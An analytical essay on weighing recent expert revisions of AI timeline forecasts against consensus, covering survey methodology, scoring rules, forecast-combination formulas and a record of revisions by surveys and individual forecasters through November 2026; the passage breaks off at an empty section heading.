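# Should recent expert revisions outweigh the consensus in forecasting AI timelines?

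## What are a revised forecast and a consensus forecast?

An AI timeline is a forecast of when artificial intelligence will reach a stated milestone. The most common milestone is artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches or beats people at most cognitive work, though almost every forecaster has their own, more exact definition. Researchers have gathered such forecasts for more than a decade from surveys, forecasting websites and standing panels of experts. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma et al., RAND, 2026) describes how the forecast dates have become much earlier over the past five years. When one forecaster announces a new date, the average of the whole field still includes many people who have not changed theirs, so a reader has to decide which number to believe.

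### Reading a timeline

A careful timeline is a probability distribution. It gives the probability that the milestone will have arrived by each future year, and the median year is the one in which that probability reaches 50%. Often, people collect only a few points on the curve. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that when AI researchers were asked in 2016 about "full automation of labor", their median answers were a 10% chance within 50 years, 50% within 100 and 90% within 200. A headline that gave only the 100-year figure would omit the 10% chance of arrival within 50 years.

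Medians also come with conditions, which are easily omitted when the figures are quoted. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports forecasts from the Forecasting Research Institute's panel of AI experts and superforecasters (people selected for high accuracy in earlier forecasting tournaments). It defines AGI as a commercially available system that can outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The panellists forecast when most of the panel would agree that such a system exists. The median expert gave an 80% chance of that happening before 2100 and, *if* it happens, a 25% chance by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065.

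So 2050 is not the year by which the experts think AGI is as likely as not. Multiplying through by 0.8 gives 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, which puts the unconditional median somewhere in the late 2050s. (This is rough, since it combines the medians of two separate questions.)

Descriptions of a revision can also mislead, because its size depends on whether it is measured by the forecast date or by the years remaining. AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has surveyed AI researchers four times about "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI), the point at which machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people. Its *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (2022) compares two of the surveys. In 2016 the 50% date was 2061, 45 years away; in 2022 it was 2059, 37 years away. The date moved two years earlier, while the wait shrank by eight years. Someone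 who thinks HLMI is equally likely to arrive in every coming year will always give the same number of years remaining, so their date moves back a year every year even though their view hasn't changed.

### Scoring a forecast

The simplest score for a forecast of a quantity is the absolute error, the distance between the forecast and the outcome. METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, tracks the length of software tasks that an AI model can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the tasks take humans. The Forecasting Research Institute's median expert expected the longest task at 80% success to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. If the figure turns out to be 6 hours, the absolute error is 2.6 hours.

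Forecasters use the Brier score for yes-or-no questions. It is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, so lower scores are better. Suppose one person gave a 90% chance that that same measure would pass 3 hours before the end of 2026, and another gave 40%. It passed in May, so the first person scores (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 and the second scores (0.4 − 1)² = 0.36. If it had stayed below 3 hours all year, they would have scored 0.81 and 0.16. Someone who answers 50% to every question always scores 0.25.

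The Brier score squares errors so that forecasters do best on average by stating what they believe. If an event's true probability is *q* and a forecaster states *p*, the expected score is (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*). The first term is smallest when *p* equals *q*, and the second is uncertainty that nobody can remove. A lucky answer can still beat a well-founded one on a single question, so it takes many resolved questions to tell skilled forecasters from lucky ones. There is not yet an agreed outcome to score AGI dates against, so most of the evidence has to come from shorter-range AI questions or from other fields.

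### Which consensus?

The consensus is the mean or median of all the forecasts in a stated group, regardless of when they were made. People use the word for at least three different things.

A survey median combines answers that people gave within the same few weeks, so the answers are all about the same age, and none is updated until someone runs the survey again. Users of a forecasting website such as Metaculus can change their forecasts at any time, so the site's running median may combine a forecast made that morning with one last updated a year ago. An average of published views, of the kind a review article compiles, uses each forecast as of the date of its paper or interview, and the oldest may come from people who have since changed their minds in private.

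Whether a forecast departs from the consensus can depend on which consensus is chosen. In early 2026, Sarma and colleagues compared the latest large survey then available, which had a median of 2047, with prediction markets and models based on trends in computing power, whose central estimates fell in the 2030s. Part of the gap comes from differing definitions. Still, a forecast of 2038 made that spring would have been well before the survey's median but roughly in line with the markets and models.

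A stale forecast is one that somebody made before relevant news and has not updated since. A two-year-old forecast is therefore not stale if nothing relevant has happened, but a forecast can also go stale within days. For example, the Forecasting Research Institute collected its answers between 20 April and 11 May 2026. When it started, the longest task at 80% success on METR's measure was 1.5 hours. On 8 May, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model, at 3 hours and 6 minutes. The forecasts that panellists had made on that question in April were now stale, but the median still included them alongside any made in the last three days.

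### What "the latest expert estimate" runs together

A news story about the latest expert estimate usually implies that the forecast is new, that experts made it, that they have changed their minds, and that they now disagree with the prevailing view. A forecast can have any of these properties without the others.

An opinion poll from October 2026 is recent and surveyed experts, but the coverage doesn't show whether they had revised their forecasts. *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026), from the Romanian technology site Playtech, covers a poll of 103 AI researchers by the publication Cybernews. Of these, 22.3% thought that AGI already existed and another 24.3% expected it within two years, much earlier than a survey median in the 2040s. But Cybernews used its own definition of AGI, a system that handles a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as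 a well-trained person. The coverage also gives no earlier answers from the same researchers, so they may have held these views for years.

A revised forecast requires two numbers from the same forecaster on the same question, and the revision is the new number minus the old. A change in a survey median doesn't establish that anyone made such a revision. AI Impacts' *FAQ* explains that the project asks almost identical questions each time, but it surveys people who have published at leading AI venues, and in 2023 it widened the pool from two venues to six. That year, people who had done their undergraduate studies in Asia were less likely to take part, and those who did expected HLMI earlier than the other respondents. A different mix of respondents could therefore shift the median even if nobody revised their forecast. I suspect many researchers did change their minds between rounds, but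 the medians don't show which ones or by how much.

 

The Forecasting Research Institute has true revisions from 264 experts and superforecasters who answered the same question in summer 2025 and again in spring 2026. They forecast the size of AI's impact on society by 2040 on a ten-level scale, not the year of AGI. Experts' mean forecast rose from 7.86 to 8.06, but that increase describes most participants poorly, since 74% stayed within one level of their earlier answer, 15% went up by more than one level and 11% went down by more than one.

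Distance from the consensus is the revised forecast minus the consensus at the same moment, and it can differ from the revision in both size and direction. Suppose the consensus is 2045. A forecaster who moves from 2060 to 2046 has made a 14-year revision and is now one year from the consensus. A second forecaster, who has said 2030 for a decade, has made no revision but is 15 years from the consensus. A third moves from 2030 to 2033, which is three years later but still 12 years earlier than the consensus.

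### Publication date and information date

A forecast can also be older than its publication date suggests. AI Impacts published its fourth survey, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, in September 2026, but the researchers had answered it in December 2024, according to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) on the Hungarian business site Portfolio. They gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2042, five years earlier than in the previous round. By publication, that date was 16 years away rather than 18, and the forecast could not reflect any AI system released in the intervening 21 months.

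The Forecasting Research Institute published its panel's AGI forecasts in June 2026, three months before the AI Impacts survey came out, but its panel answered about 16 months later than the survey's respondents. Sorting the two by publication date therefore makes the older forecasts look like the newer ones.

Survey results can appear years after the answers were collected. Müller and Bostrom posted *Future progress in artificial intelligence* to a preprint server in 2025, but it reports the results of a questionnaire they sent out in 2012 and 2013. The third AI Impacts survey collected answers in October 2023 and appeared as a preprint, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, in 2024 and in a journal in October 2025. When the journal version appeared, the trade site PYMNTS reported in *AI Experts Predict Human-Level Intelligence Could Arrive by 2047* that researchers had released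 the survey "this month", although the answers were two years old. The relevant date for weighing a forecast is the last day on which the forecaster could have taken new evidence into account.

### What a revision is made of

A forecaster who moves from 2050 to 2038 has made a revision of 12 years. That number can contain four quite different ingredients.

Forecasters may revise a forecast because of news, meaning something the old forecast could not have reflected, such as METR's measurement in May. They may also change their model and reason differently about the same evidence, perhaps deciding that progress in software will carry over to other work sooner than they had assumed. The new reasoning may be better, or it may be a popular mistake. Sarma and colleagues observe that people with similar training, in the same organisations and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions,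 so a switch from one of those conclusions to another is weak evidence by itself.

A forecast also depends on how the event is defined. In the December 2024 survey, the 50% date was 2042 for HLMI and 2098 for the automation of every occupation. Portfolio notes that the survey team does not know why the gap is so wide, though definitions and wording may account for part of it. A forecaster who switched from one definition to the other would appear to have revised by 56 years. Smaller inconsistencies are common. The Forecasting Research Institute's own article uses a 90th-percentile standard for AGI in its main text, but a footnote defines AGI by *top* human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. When another team reran the AI Impacts survey in 2019, it reworded the definition of HLMI, which limits comparison with the other rounds, according to AI Impacts' *2022 Expert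 Survey on Progress in AI* (2022).

The last component is noise. People asked for a probability distribution over decades do not already have one in mind, and they may give a different one on a different day. According to Sarma and colleagues, wording alone can move estimates under a single definition by 10 to 15 years. That is as large as many of the revisions that make headlines.

News is the only part of a revision that gives a clear reason for more weight, because it is the only part that a stale forecast is certain to lack. A better model deserves weight too, but that depends on the quality of its argument, which someone has to assess, and not on when the forecaster adopted it. If a forecaster has changed definitions, the forecasts have to be adjusted before they can be compared. Noise deserves no weight. News stops being a reason to favor the reviser once the rest of the group has taken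 it into account. A reviser who has absorbed METR's result has information that a consensus from April lacks, but has no advantage on that point over a consensus that everyone updated in June. Forecasters seldom publish this breakdown, so outsiders have to infer it from the reasons they give.

### Three claims

People who favour recent revisions over the consensus may have any of three claims in mind:

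1. Newer forecasts are more accurate than older forecasts of the same event.
2. A revision predicts where the consensus will move next.
3. A revision predicts the outcome, so that shifting from the consensus towards the reviser's number reduces the error.

Suppose the consensus forecast is 2045 and a respected forecaster moves from 2045 to 2035. A year later, the consensus has moved to 2039. The milestone then arrives in 2052. The revision correctly predicted which way the consensus would move, but it was wrong by 17 years, while the original consensus was wrong by 7. The first claim can also hold without the third. Forecasts tend to improve as an event approaches and evidence accumulates, and that could be true of forecasters on average even if those who depart furthest from the group overshoot.

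## How have forecasts of AI timelines been revised?

Most published AI timelines have moved earlier since 2022. Several prominent forecasters moved theirs later during 2025, then reversed direction in early 2026, and some of them moved sharply earlier again in November 2026. These revisions are hard to compare, partly because the largest surveys have different respondents each time and partly because forecasters keep changing what they are forecasting.

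### The AI Impacts surveys

The longest series of forecasts comes from the AI Impacts question about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). According to Portfolio, the year by which respondents gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving went from 2061 in the 2016 round to 2059 in 2022, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in December 2024. These forecasts assume that science continues undisrupted, a condition that *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* attaches to its headline result, so a delay caused by a long war or a moratorium on research would not prove them wrong.

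Sarma and colleagues describe the change in the HLMI forecast between the 2022 and 2023 surveys as a 13-year shift. (Portfolio's dates are 12 years apart, probably because of rounding or a later re-estimate.) They also report a 48-year shift for the full automation of labour, from 2164 to 2116. Although the second shift is much larger in years, both shortened the forecast wait by about 35%, from 37 years to 24 for HLMI and from 142 years to 93 for full automation.

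The obvious explanation for this jump, the largest in the series, is that OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4 between the two rounds. But AI Impacts also widened its pool of respondents in 2023, the largest known change in who was surveyed, and that may account for some of the jump. A general rewrite of the questions can be ruled out as the cause, because they hardly changed.

The next revision, from 2047 to 2042, is easier to interpret because both rounds drew on six venues, although they didn't survey a fixed panel. In the latest round, AI Impacts sent invitations to 19,874 email addresses and received 2,052 responses. It kept 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake. The survey team thinks researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, since those companies publish less and less at the venues the survey recruits from. If those researchers expect HLMI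 sooner than academics do, their shrinking share of the sample would push the median later and hide some of the change in the field's views.

The dates also depend on how the analyst combines thousands of individual curves into one. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* considers taking the median of respondents' probabilities for each year, and rates the effect of this choice on the combined forecast as high, with very low confidence that it is an improvement. Anyone comparing two rounds therefore needs to check that the same method produced both dates.

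### How a median can move when nobody changes their mind

Suppose five researchers answer a survey, and their median dates for AGI are 2032, 2038, 2045, 2055 and 2070. The group's median is 2045. A year later, the researcher who said 2070 doesn't respond, and a new respondent says 2035. The answers are now 2032, 2035, 2038, 2045 and 2055, so the group's median is 2038, even though the other four researchers repeated their earlier answers.

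A journalist could truthfully report that the expert median had moved seven years earlier, even though nobody in either group had revised a forecast. Using the mean does not help, because it also falls seven years, from 2048 to 2041.

Conversely, the median can stay the same when people change their forecasts. If the same five people answer again, and the one at 2032 moves to 2028 while the one at 2070 moves to 2050, the median is still 2045.

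Replacing one person out of five is a lot of turnover, and a single newcomer can hardly affect a survey of 1,580 people. But the results of a large survey can still shift if the newcomers as a group differ from the people they replace. Comparing only the people who answered both times avoids this problem. In the example, those four people did not change their forecasts.

### The same people, nine months apart

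The Forecasting Research Institute can track how forecasters revise their views because its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) surveys the same participants repeatedly. However, its AGI dates don't show a revision, because the institute published them without earlier answers to the same question. The conditional median was 2047 among superforecasters and 2050 among experts.

It did repeat its question about AI's impact on society by 2040, in Wave 1 and again in Wave 8. The question uses the ten levels of the Technological Richter Scale, devised by the forecaster Nate Silver. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity, and level 9 is a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture.

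Among people who answered both times, the superforecasters' mean rose from 7.50 to 7.89, about twice the experts' increase, while the public's rose only from 7.18 to 7.25. The superforecasters' mean started below the experts', and the gap between them shrank by about half.

Although forecasts rose on net, 11% of experts and superforecasters lowered theirs by more than one level over the same nine months of AI progress. Some of the 74% whose forecasts changed by one level or less may also have revised their views appreciably, since one level is the difference between electricity and agriculture. The share of experts who thought "technology of the century" was the most likely level rose from 38% to 53%, and the superforecasters' most common choice moved from "technology of the decade" to "technology of the century".

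None of this translates directly into dates for AGI. A panellist could now expect AI to have a larger impact by 2040 because AGI seems nearer, or because they think that systems short of AGI will matter more.

### Metaculus

Metaculus has separate questions for "weakly general AI" and a stronger version, and resolves both by capability thresholds. Sarma and colleagues say that estimates on such questions have fallen from about 50 years to about five, even where the threshold includes robotics. These figures are rounded, and language models wrote most of the first draft of the review they come from, which researchers then checked and revised. However, the surveys also show timelines getting shorter.

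More recently, the median date on Metaculus's weakly general question moved the other way, and was later in July 2026 than in August 2025. But these readings are eleven months apart, so the expected wait could have stayed the same or even shrunk. Two readings also can't show whether the median reversed direction in between, as many individual forecasters did during those months. And because anyone can join a Metaculus question or stop updating their forecast, here too the median could have moved because the group of forecasters changed.

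### Two forecasters with a long record

Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland work at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group best known for *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of rapid AI progress published in April 2025. The group's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) lists both men's past median forecasts for when AGI would arrive. They now define AGI as an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, which they call Top-Expert-Dominating AI, or TED-AI.

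| Forecast made | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 2070 | unknown |
| Early 2020 | 2050 | unknown |
| November 2020 | 2030 | unknown |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2022 | 2027 (December) | 2050 (July) |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | about mid-2029 | about mid-2033 |

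(The last row subtracts the year and a half by which they said their medians had moved.)

Kokotajlo made his largest revision, of 40 years, between 2018 and November 2020, before most of the public had heard of large language models. The size of that revision is uncertain because his 2018 median is a guess based on the 30% chance he gave by 2040, and his November 2020 number was for a "point of no return", not for AGI. In November 2023 he gave 2027 as the year in which AI could automate 99% of fully remote jobs. The column combines these forecasts, so some of the changes it shows may come from differences in wording.

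In July 2022, Lifland moved his forecast a decade earlier, to 2050, because he and other forecasters had badly underestimated progress on two benchmarks, MATH and MMLU. That revision was clearly a response to new evidence. He says he has forgotten why he moved his forecast from 2038 to 2035 in mid-2024, but that the change came at least partly from spending time around people with shorter timelines. So even a forecaster who keeps careful records can't always say how much of a revision was based on evidence, and revisions by different forecasters may not be independent.

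### The move later in 2025

Both men pushed their forecasts later during 2025, for somewhat different reasons. Kokotajlo moved his from 2027 in January to 2028 in February. He credited an argument about the gaps between benchmark scores and real work that Lifland and a colleague, Nikola Jurkovic, had been developing. He said an apparent slowdown in pretraining had probably made him receptive to it. By November he said events were running somewhat slower than the *AI 2027* scenario, and his median was around 2030.

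Lifland moved his forecast from 2031 in April to 2033 in July, after the team corrected errors in its forecasting model and saw evidence of "downlift", in which AI tools slow programmers down. In November he moved it to 2035, based on intermediate results from a new model. Much of the four-year revision therefore came from changes in his reasoning rather than from new successes or failures of AI systems.

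Press coverage made the change look bigger than it was. The AI Futures Project says that the Guardian, the Independent and others compared its old mode, the single most likely year, with a new median. When a distribution has a long tail of late dates, as most AI timelines do, the mode comes before the median, so comparing an old mode with a new median adds years to the apparent revision. In April 2025 the mode was 2027, but Kokotajlo's median was 2028 and Lifland's was 2031. Kokotajlo's median moved by roughly two and a half years between April 2025 and January 2026.

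### What changed in early 2026

Forecasts reversed direction within three months, moving earlier after having moved later. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) revises the forecasts for an Automated Coder (AC), the point at which an AGI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030.

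The forecasts rely heavily on METR's time horizons. The group switched to a newer version of METR's measurements and added results for Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6. Kokotajlo and Lifland had both estimated that the time horizon was doubling every 5.5 months, but Kokotajlo now estimated 4 months and Lifland 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered the 80%-success time horizon he thought an AC would need from three years of human work to one, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

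Lowering the requirement brings the date closer even if the trend doesn't change. The group doesn't say how much of its revision comes from this, but a simple extrapolation gives a rough estimate. It assumes a constant doubling time and counts a year of work as 2,000 hours. The 80% horizon on METR's chart, which was 1.5 hours in April 2026, would then need about 12 doublings to reach three years of work and about 10.4 to reach one year.

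| Horizon that an AC needs | Doubling every 5.5 months | Doubling every 4 months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years of work | 66 months | 48 months |
| 1 year of work | 57 months | 42 months |

The two changes together remove 24 months. Lowering the requirement accounts for six to nine of those months, depending on which change is applied first. By this estimate, the lower requirement explains between a quarter and a little over a third of Kokotajlo's revision, and the faster doubling time explains the rest. These proportions are rough, because progress speeds up over time in the group's actual model, which reaches an AC sooner than this table does.

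Lifland's forecast moved by about as much as Kokotajlo's, although the group lists the lower requirement only for Kokotajlo. The faster trend could therefore produce a revision of this size without a lower requirement, at least for someone who started with a later date and had more doublings left to speed up.

Evidence and judgement are still hard to separate. The faster doubling time came partly from the group's further analysis of data it already had. Opus 4.6 also affected Kokotajlo's forecast twice, as a new point on the trend and as the reason for lowering the requirement. Both uses can be legitimate, since a model may have a longer time horizon and also be more useful than its time horizon would lead one to expect. But someone who accepts METR's data could reasonably adopt the faster trend and keep the old requirement.

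The group also cites the commercial success of coding agents. Anthropic's Claude Code had reached more than $2.5 billion in annualised revenue by early February, nine months after its release. The group gives a little weight to researchers at AI companies who continued to expect automated AI research sooner than it did, but notes that many other researchers have longer timelines.

### Other people who forecast more than once

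In spring 2026 the forecasting company FutureSearch checked whether a wider group of repeat forecasters had revised their timelines in the same way. Each had made at least two forecasts with specific dates and some indication of uncertainty. The forecasts had to be about something close to AI that can automate most purely cognitive labour better, faster and more cheaply than humans.

Most forecasts moved earlier in 2023 and 2024. During 2025, the forecaager Peter Wildeford and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, moved their forecasts later, as did Kokotajlo, Lifland and the Metaculus community. Only Benjamin Todd moved his earlier that year. Between January and April 2026, everyone who changed their forecast moved it earlier.

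FutureSearch attaches substantial caveats to this. It interpreted "similar definition" generously, and some individuals had switched definitions between forecasts. It rounded the dates on which people made their forecasts to four points: 2023 or before, early 2025, late 2025 and April 2026, so a forecast from August 2025 could count as late 2025. It also had to guess at many of the 80% intervals because people expressed uncertainty in different ways.

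The comparison also has a selection problem, because the unanimity in early 2026 is only among people who changed their forecasts. It leaves out anyone who looked at the same evidence and saw no reason to change, and people whose views haven't changed have less reason to publish an update. The comparison is good evidence that the reversal went beyond two colleagues at one organisation, but it doesn't show what share of forecasters reversed or whether anyone could have predicted the reversal.

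### August and November 2026

On 16 August 2026 the AI Futures Project published another update, with slightly earlier dates. Besides time horizons, the project now extrapolated AI company revenue and "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2x, that the excess over 1x was doubling every five months, and that an AC would correspond to 20x. On these estimates, the excess has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date around May 2028.

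The three methods produced similar dates, which made Kokotajlo somewhat more confident. The agreement deserves some caution because the authors acknowledge that they may have subconsciously chosen parameters that confirmed their existing views, and Lifland had seen the simple uplift model's results before he set his own parameters.

The August update also made all of the group's dates from then on conditional on progress going as fast as technically feasible. Previously the group had not settled whether it was predicting when milestones would actually arrive or when they would arrive if nobody slowed AI down. An August date and an earlier one may therefore be forecasts of slightly different things.

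A much larger revision followed three months later. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published on 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast that a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) would probably arrive in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. The SAR threshold is roughly the point at which a company would rather use only automated researchers than the best human researchers without any AI. In August, Kokotajlo had given a 50% chance of an SAR arriving before 2029. Lifland's previous median was about 2030, according to a statement quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026). The group also gave TED-AI a 35% to 65% chance of arriving before 2028.

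The main cause of the November revisions was a METR investigation of Anthropic. According to Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, METR spent 11 weeks examining the company's internal data and concluded that Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of its own AI in research. The data included three internal models stronger than any the public had seen. Outside forecasters could not have had this evidence before, so November is the clearest example in the record of revisions prompted by new evidence. They still cannot check all of it, because Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind the 80% figure.

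People disagree about how surprising it should have been. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz points out that six weeks earlier the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 had already estimated a speedup of at least 1.5x. He made only minor changes to his own forecast, and thinks many of the larger revisions corrected an earlier failure to take the companies' statements seriously. If he is right, those forecasters' previous dates were already out of date, and part of the November jump should have come in the preceding months. He also puts the chance of an SAR in 2027 somewhat below 50%, so he disagrees with the group about the probability itself as well as when forecasts should have changed.

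Naam objects to the evidence itself in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, arguing that benchmarks favour tidy tasks that a computer can grade, and that data from inside OpenAI and Google show AI handling much shorter tasks in real work. He says the length of real tasks that AI could complete at OpenAI with 80% success grew far more slowly from June to October than *AI 2027* or extrapolations of METR's chart would predict. This doesn't directly contradict METR, which was studying a different company and relied partly on test scores. The disagreement is about whether faster gains on tests will carry over to the research work an SAR would have to do, and a forecaster who doubts this has reason to revise by less.

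### Who moved, when and why

| Who | Period | Milestone | Change | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts respondents | 2016 to 2022 | HLMI | 2061 to 2059 | Unknown; different respondents |
| AI Impacts respondents | 2022 to October 2023 | HLMI | 2059 to 2047 | Probably ChatGPT and GPT-4; perhaps the wider pool |
| AI Impacts respondents | October 2023 to December 2024 | HLMI | 2047 to 2042 | Unknown; different respondents |
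| LEAP panel, matched | Summer 2025 to spring 2026 | AI's impact by 2040 | Up 0.20 levels (experts) and 0.39 (superforecasters) | Mixed; most people moved little |
| Metaculus users | August 2025 to July 2026 | "Weakly general AI" | Later | Unknown; changing participants |
| Kokotajlo | April 2025 to January 2026 | TED-AI | 2028 to December 2030 | Progress slower than *AI 2027* |
| Lifland | April 2025 to January 2026 | TED-AI | 2031 to January 2035 | Corrected model, then a new one; "downlift" |
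| Other repeat forecasters | 2025 | Most cognitive labour | Mostly later | Varied |
| Other repeat forecasters | January to April 2026 | Most cognitive labour | Earlier, among those who moved | Varied |
| Kokotajlo | January to April 2026 | AC | Late 2029 to mid-2028 | Faster METR trend; lower requirement |
| Lifland | January to April 2026 | AC | Early 2032 to mid-2030 | Faster METR trend |
| Kokotajlo | August to November 2026 | SAR | 50% before 2029, to probably in 2027 | METR's report on Anthropic |
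| Lifland | By November 2026 | SAR | About 2030 to 2027 | METR's report on Anthropic |

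## When should a newer forecast outweigh an older consensus?

A newer forecast should replace the consensus entirely if the forecaster has all the evidence behind the consensus, has additional evidence, and reasons well. Revised AGI forecasts rarely meet all three conditions. When they don't, how to weight the newer forecast against the consensus depends on how accurate each tends to be and how often both are wrong in the same direction.

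### When the reviser has all the evidence

Suppose a panel has studied METR's public measurements and settled on 2040. A forecaster who knows those measurements and the panel's reasoning then sees an unpublished result and moves to 2032. If she has weighed everything properly, her date already accounts for the panel's evidence, so averaging it with 2040 would count that evidence twice and give the new result too little weight. The consensus should get no weight in this case, however large the panel is.

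In *Robust Forecast Aggregation*, Arieli, Babichenko and Smorodinsky (2017) analyse this situation, in which one expert has all the information the other has plus a private signal. In one example, an expert with no evidence says 50%, while a second expert has learnt the outcome and says 0% or 100%. Averaging the two forecasts gives 25% or 75%, for a Brier score of 0.0625. The informed expert's forecast alone would have scored zero.

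A newer forecast is most likely to include all the information behind an older one when both come from the same person, since most people still know what they knew last year. Even then, the older forecast can be useful. If the two differ partly because people's answers vary from day to day, averaging them cancels some of that noise.

Other people's forecasts fit less well. A reviser can look up the median of the AI Impacts survey but not what each of the 1,580 respondents had in mind.

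### When nobody can tell who knows more

A reader often sees two probabilities without knowing which forecaster is better informed. Arieli and colleagues study what a method of combining them can guarantee in this situation. They measure a method by its regret, which is how much worse, in the worst case, its expected Brier score is than that of someone who has seen all the evidence.

If one expert has all the other's evidence but the reader doesn't know which expert that is, the lowest regret that any method can guarantee is about 0.0225. Simple averaging can lead to regret as high as 0.0625. Siding with whoever is closer to 0% or 100% can lead to regret of 0.071 or more, because the bolder expert may have less evidence. In one example, an expert with partial evidence says 20% and an expert who has seen the same evidence and more says 70%, so this rule picks the less-informed forecast of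 20%.

The method that achieves 0.0225 weights each probability *p* by 1/(*p*(1 − *p*)) when the two forecasts are no more than 40 percentage points apart, so it only slightly favours the forecast further from 50%. Suppose the consensus gives AGI a 30% chance by 2035 and a revised forecast gives it 60%. The weights are 0.53 and 0.47, and the combined probability is 44%, close to the simple average of 45%.

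The guarantee disappears if there is no limit on how the experts' evidence can overlap. For example, two people might each see one of two tossed coins and forecast whether the coins match. Each says 50%, although together they know the answer. A reader who sees only the two forecasts can do no better than to say 50% too, which gives a regret of 0.25.

Knowing more about the forecasters helps in one of these situations. Chen, Peng and Tang (2026), in *Prior-Agnostic Robust Forecast Aggregation*, suppose that the reader also knows how each expert's forecasts are distributed across all the evidence the expert might have seen. If one expert has all the other's evidence, the reader can then identify and follow that expert, with no regret. If the experts' evidence can overlap in any way, the regret is still 0.25. Nobody has such a record for AGI forecasters, but readers can sometimes establish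 directly who had more evidence, for instance from the dates of their survey responses.

### The weight for two imperfect forecasts

Each forecast usually reflects something that the other lacks. John Bates and Clive Granger studied this case in *The Combination of Forecasts* (1969), using two sets of forecasts of airline passenger numbers. Granger (2001) recalled that a simple average of the two had beaten both, which raised the question of whether unequal weights would do even better.

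Their answer needs three numbers. Let *s_r* be the spread of the reviser's errors, meaning their standard deviation over many similar forecasts, and let *s_c* be the spread of the consensus's errors. Let *k* be the correlation between the two sets of errors: 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they always rise and fall together. Assume that neither forecast is too early or too late on average. If the reviser gets weight *w* and the consensus gets 1 − *w*, the average squared error of the combination is

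*w*²*s_r*² + (1 − *w*)²*s_c*² + 2*w*(1 − *w*)*k*·*s_r*·*s_c*

Plotted against *w*, this is a U-shaped curve, and its lowest point is at

*w* = (*s_c*² − *k*·*s_r*·*s_c*) / (*s_r*² + *s_c*² − 2*k*·*s_r*·*s_c*)

Suppose the consensus is 2040 with an error spread of 6 years, and the revised forecast is 2032.

| Reviser's error spread | Correlation | Weight on reviser | Combined date | Combined error spread |
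|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 years | 0.3 | 0.77 | 2033.9 | 3.7 years |
| 4 years | 2/3 | 1 | 2032 | 4.0 years |
| 4 years | 0.8 | 1.24 | 2030.1 | 3.9 years |
| 8 years | 0.3 | 0.30 | 2037.6 | 5.4 years |

When the reviser's errors have a spread of 4 years and a correlation of 0.3 with the consensus's errors, the reviser is clearly more accurate and gets about three quarters of the weight. The consensus gets the rest because its errors mostly have other causes, so they sometimes cancel the reviser's. The benefit is small, since ignoring the consensus would raise the error spread only from 3.7 years to 4.

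At a correlation of 2/3, the consensus has all of the reviser's error plus some unrelated error, so giving it any weight only adds noise. This is a numerical example of the reviser who has all the evidence. In *The forecast combination puzzle*, Claeskens, Magnus and colleagues show that, in general, both weights lie between 0 and 1 only if the correlation is below the smaller spread divided by the larger, which here is 4/6.

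A correlation of 0.8 is above that limit, so the combined date is earlier than either forecast. Under these assumptions, the two forecasts tend to be wrong for the same reasons, and the consensus tends to be further off. If the consensus date is later than the reviser's, both are probably too late, and the reviser has corrected only part of the shared error. The best guess is therefore earlier than the reviser's date of 2032.

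Anyone moving a date to 2030 on that basis should check the inputs first. The denominator of the formula is the average squared gap between the two forecasts. With a correlation of 0.8, a typical gap would be 3.7 years, but the actual gap is 8 years. A disagreement that large suggests that the errors are less correlated than assumed, or that one of the spreads is too small. With a correlation of 0.3, the typical gap would be 6.1 years, which is closer to the actual gap.

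If the reviser's error spread is 8 years, her weight drops to 0.30. One person's forecast can be noisier than a group average even when it contains newer evidence. She still gets some weight because her errors are mostly unrelated to those of the consensus. If the correlation between their errors rose to 0.75, her weight would fall to zero.

The teaching notes *Combination of Forecasts* point out that when two forecasts are equally accurate, the best weight on each is one half, whatever their correlation. So the claim that a reviser "shares most of the crowd's information" doesn't justify giving her more or less weight without a further claim about who is more accurate.

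### What breaks the formula

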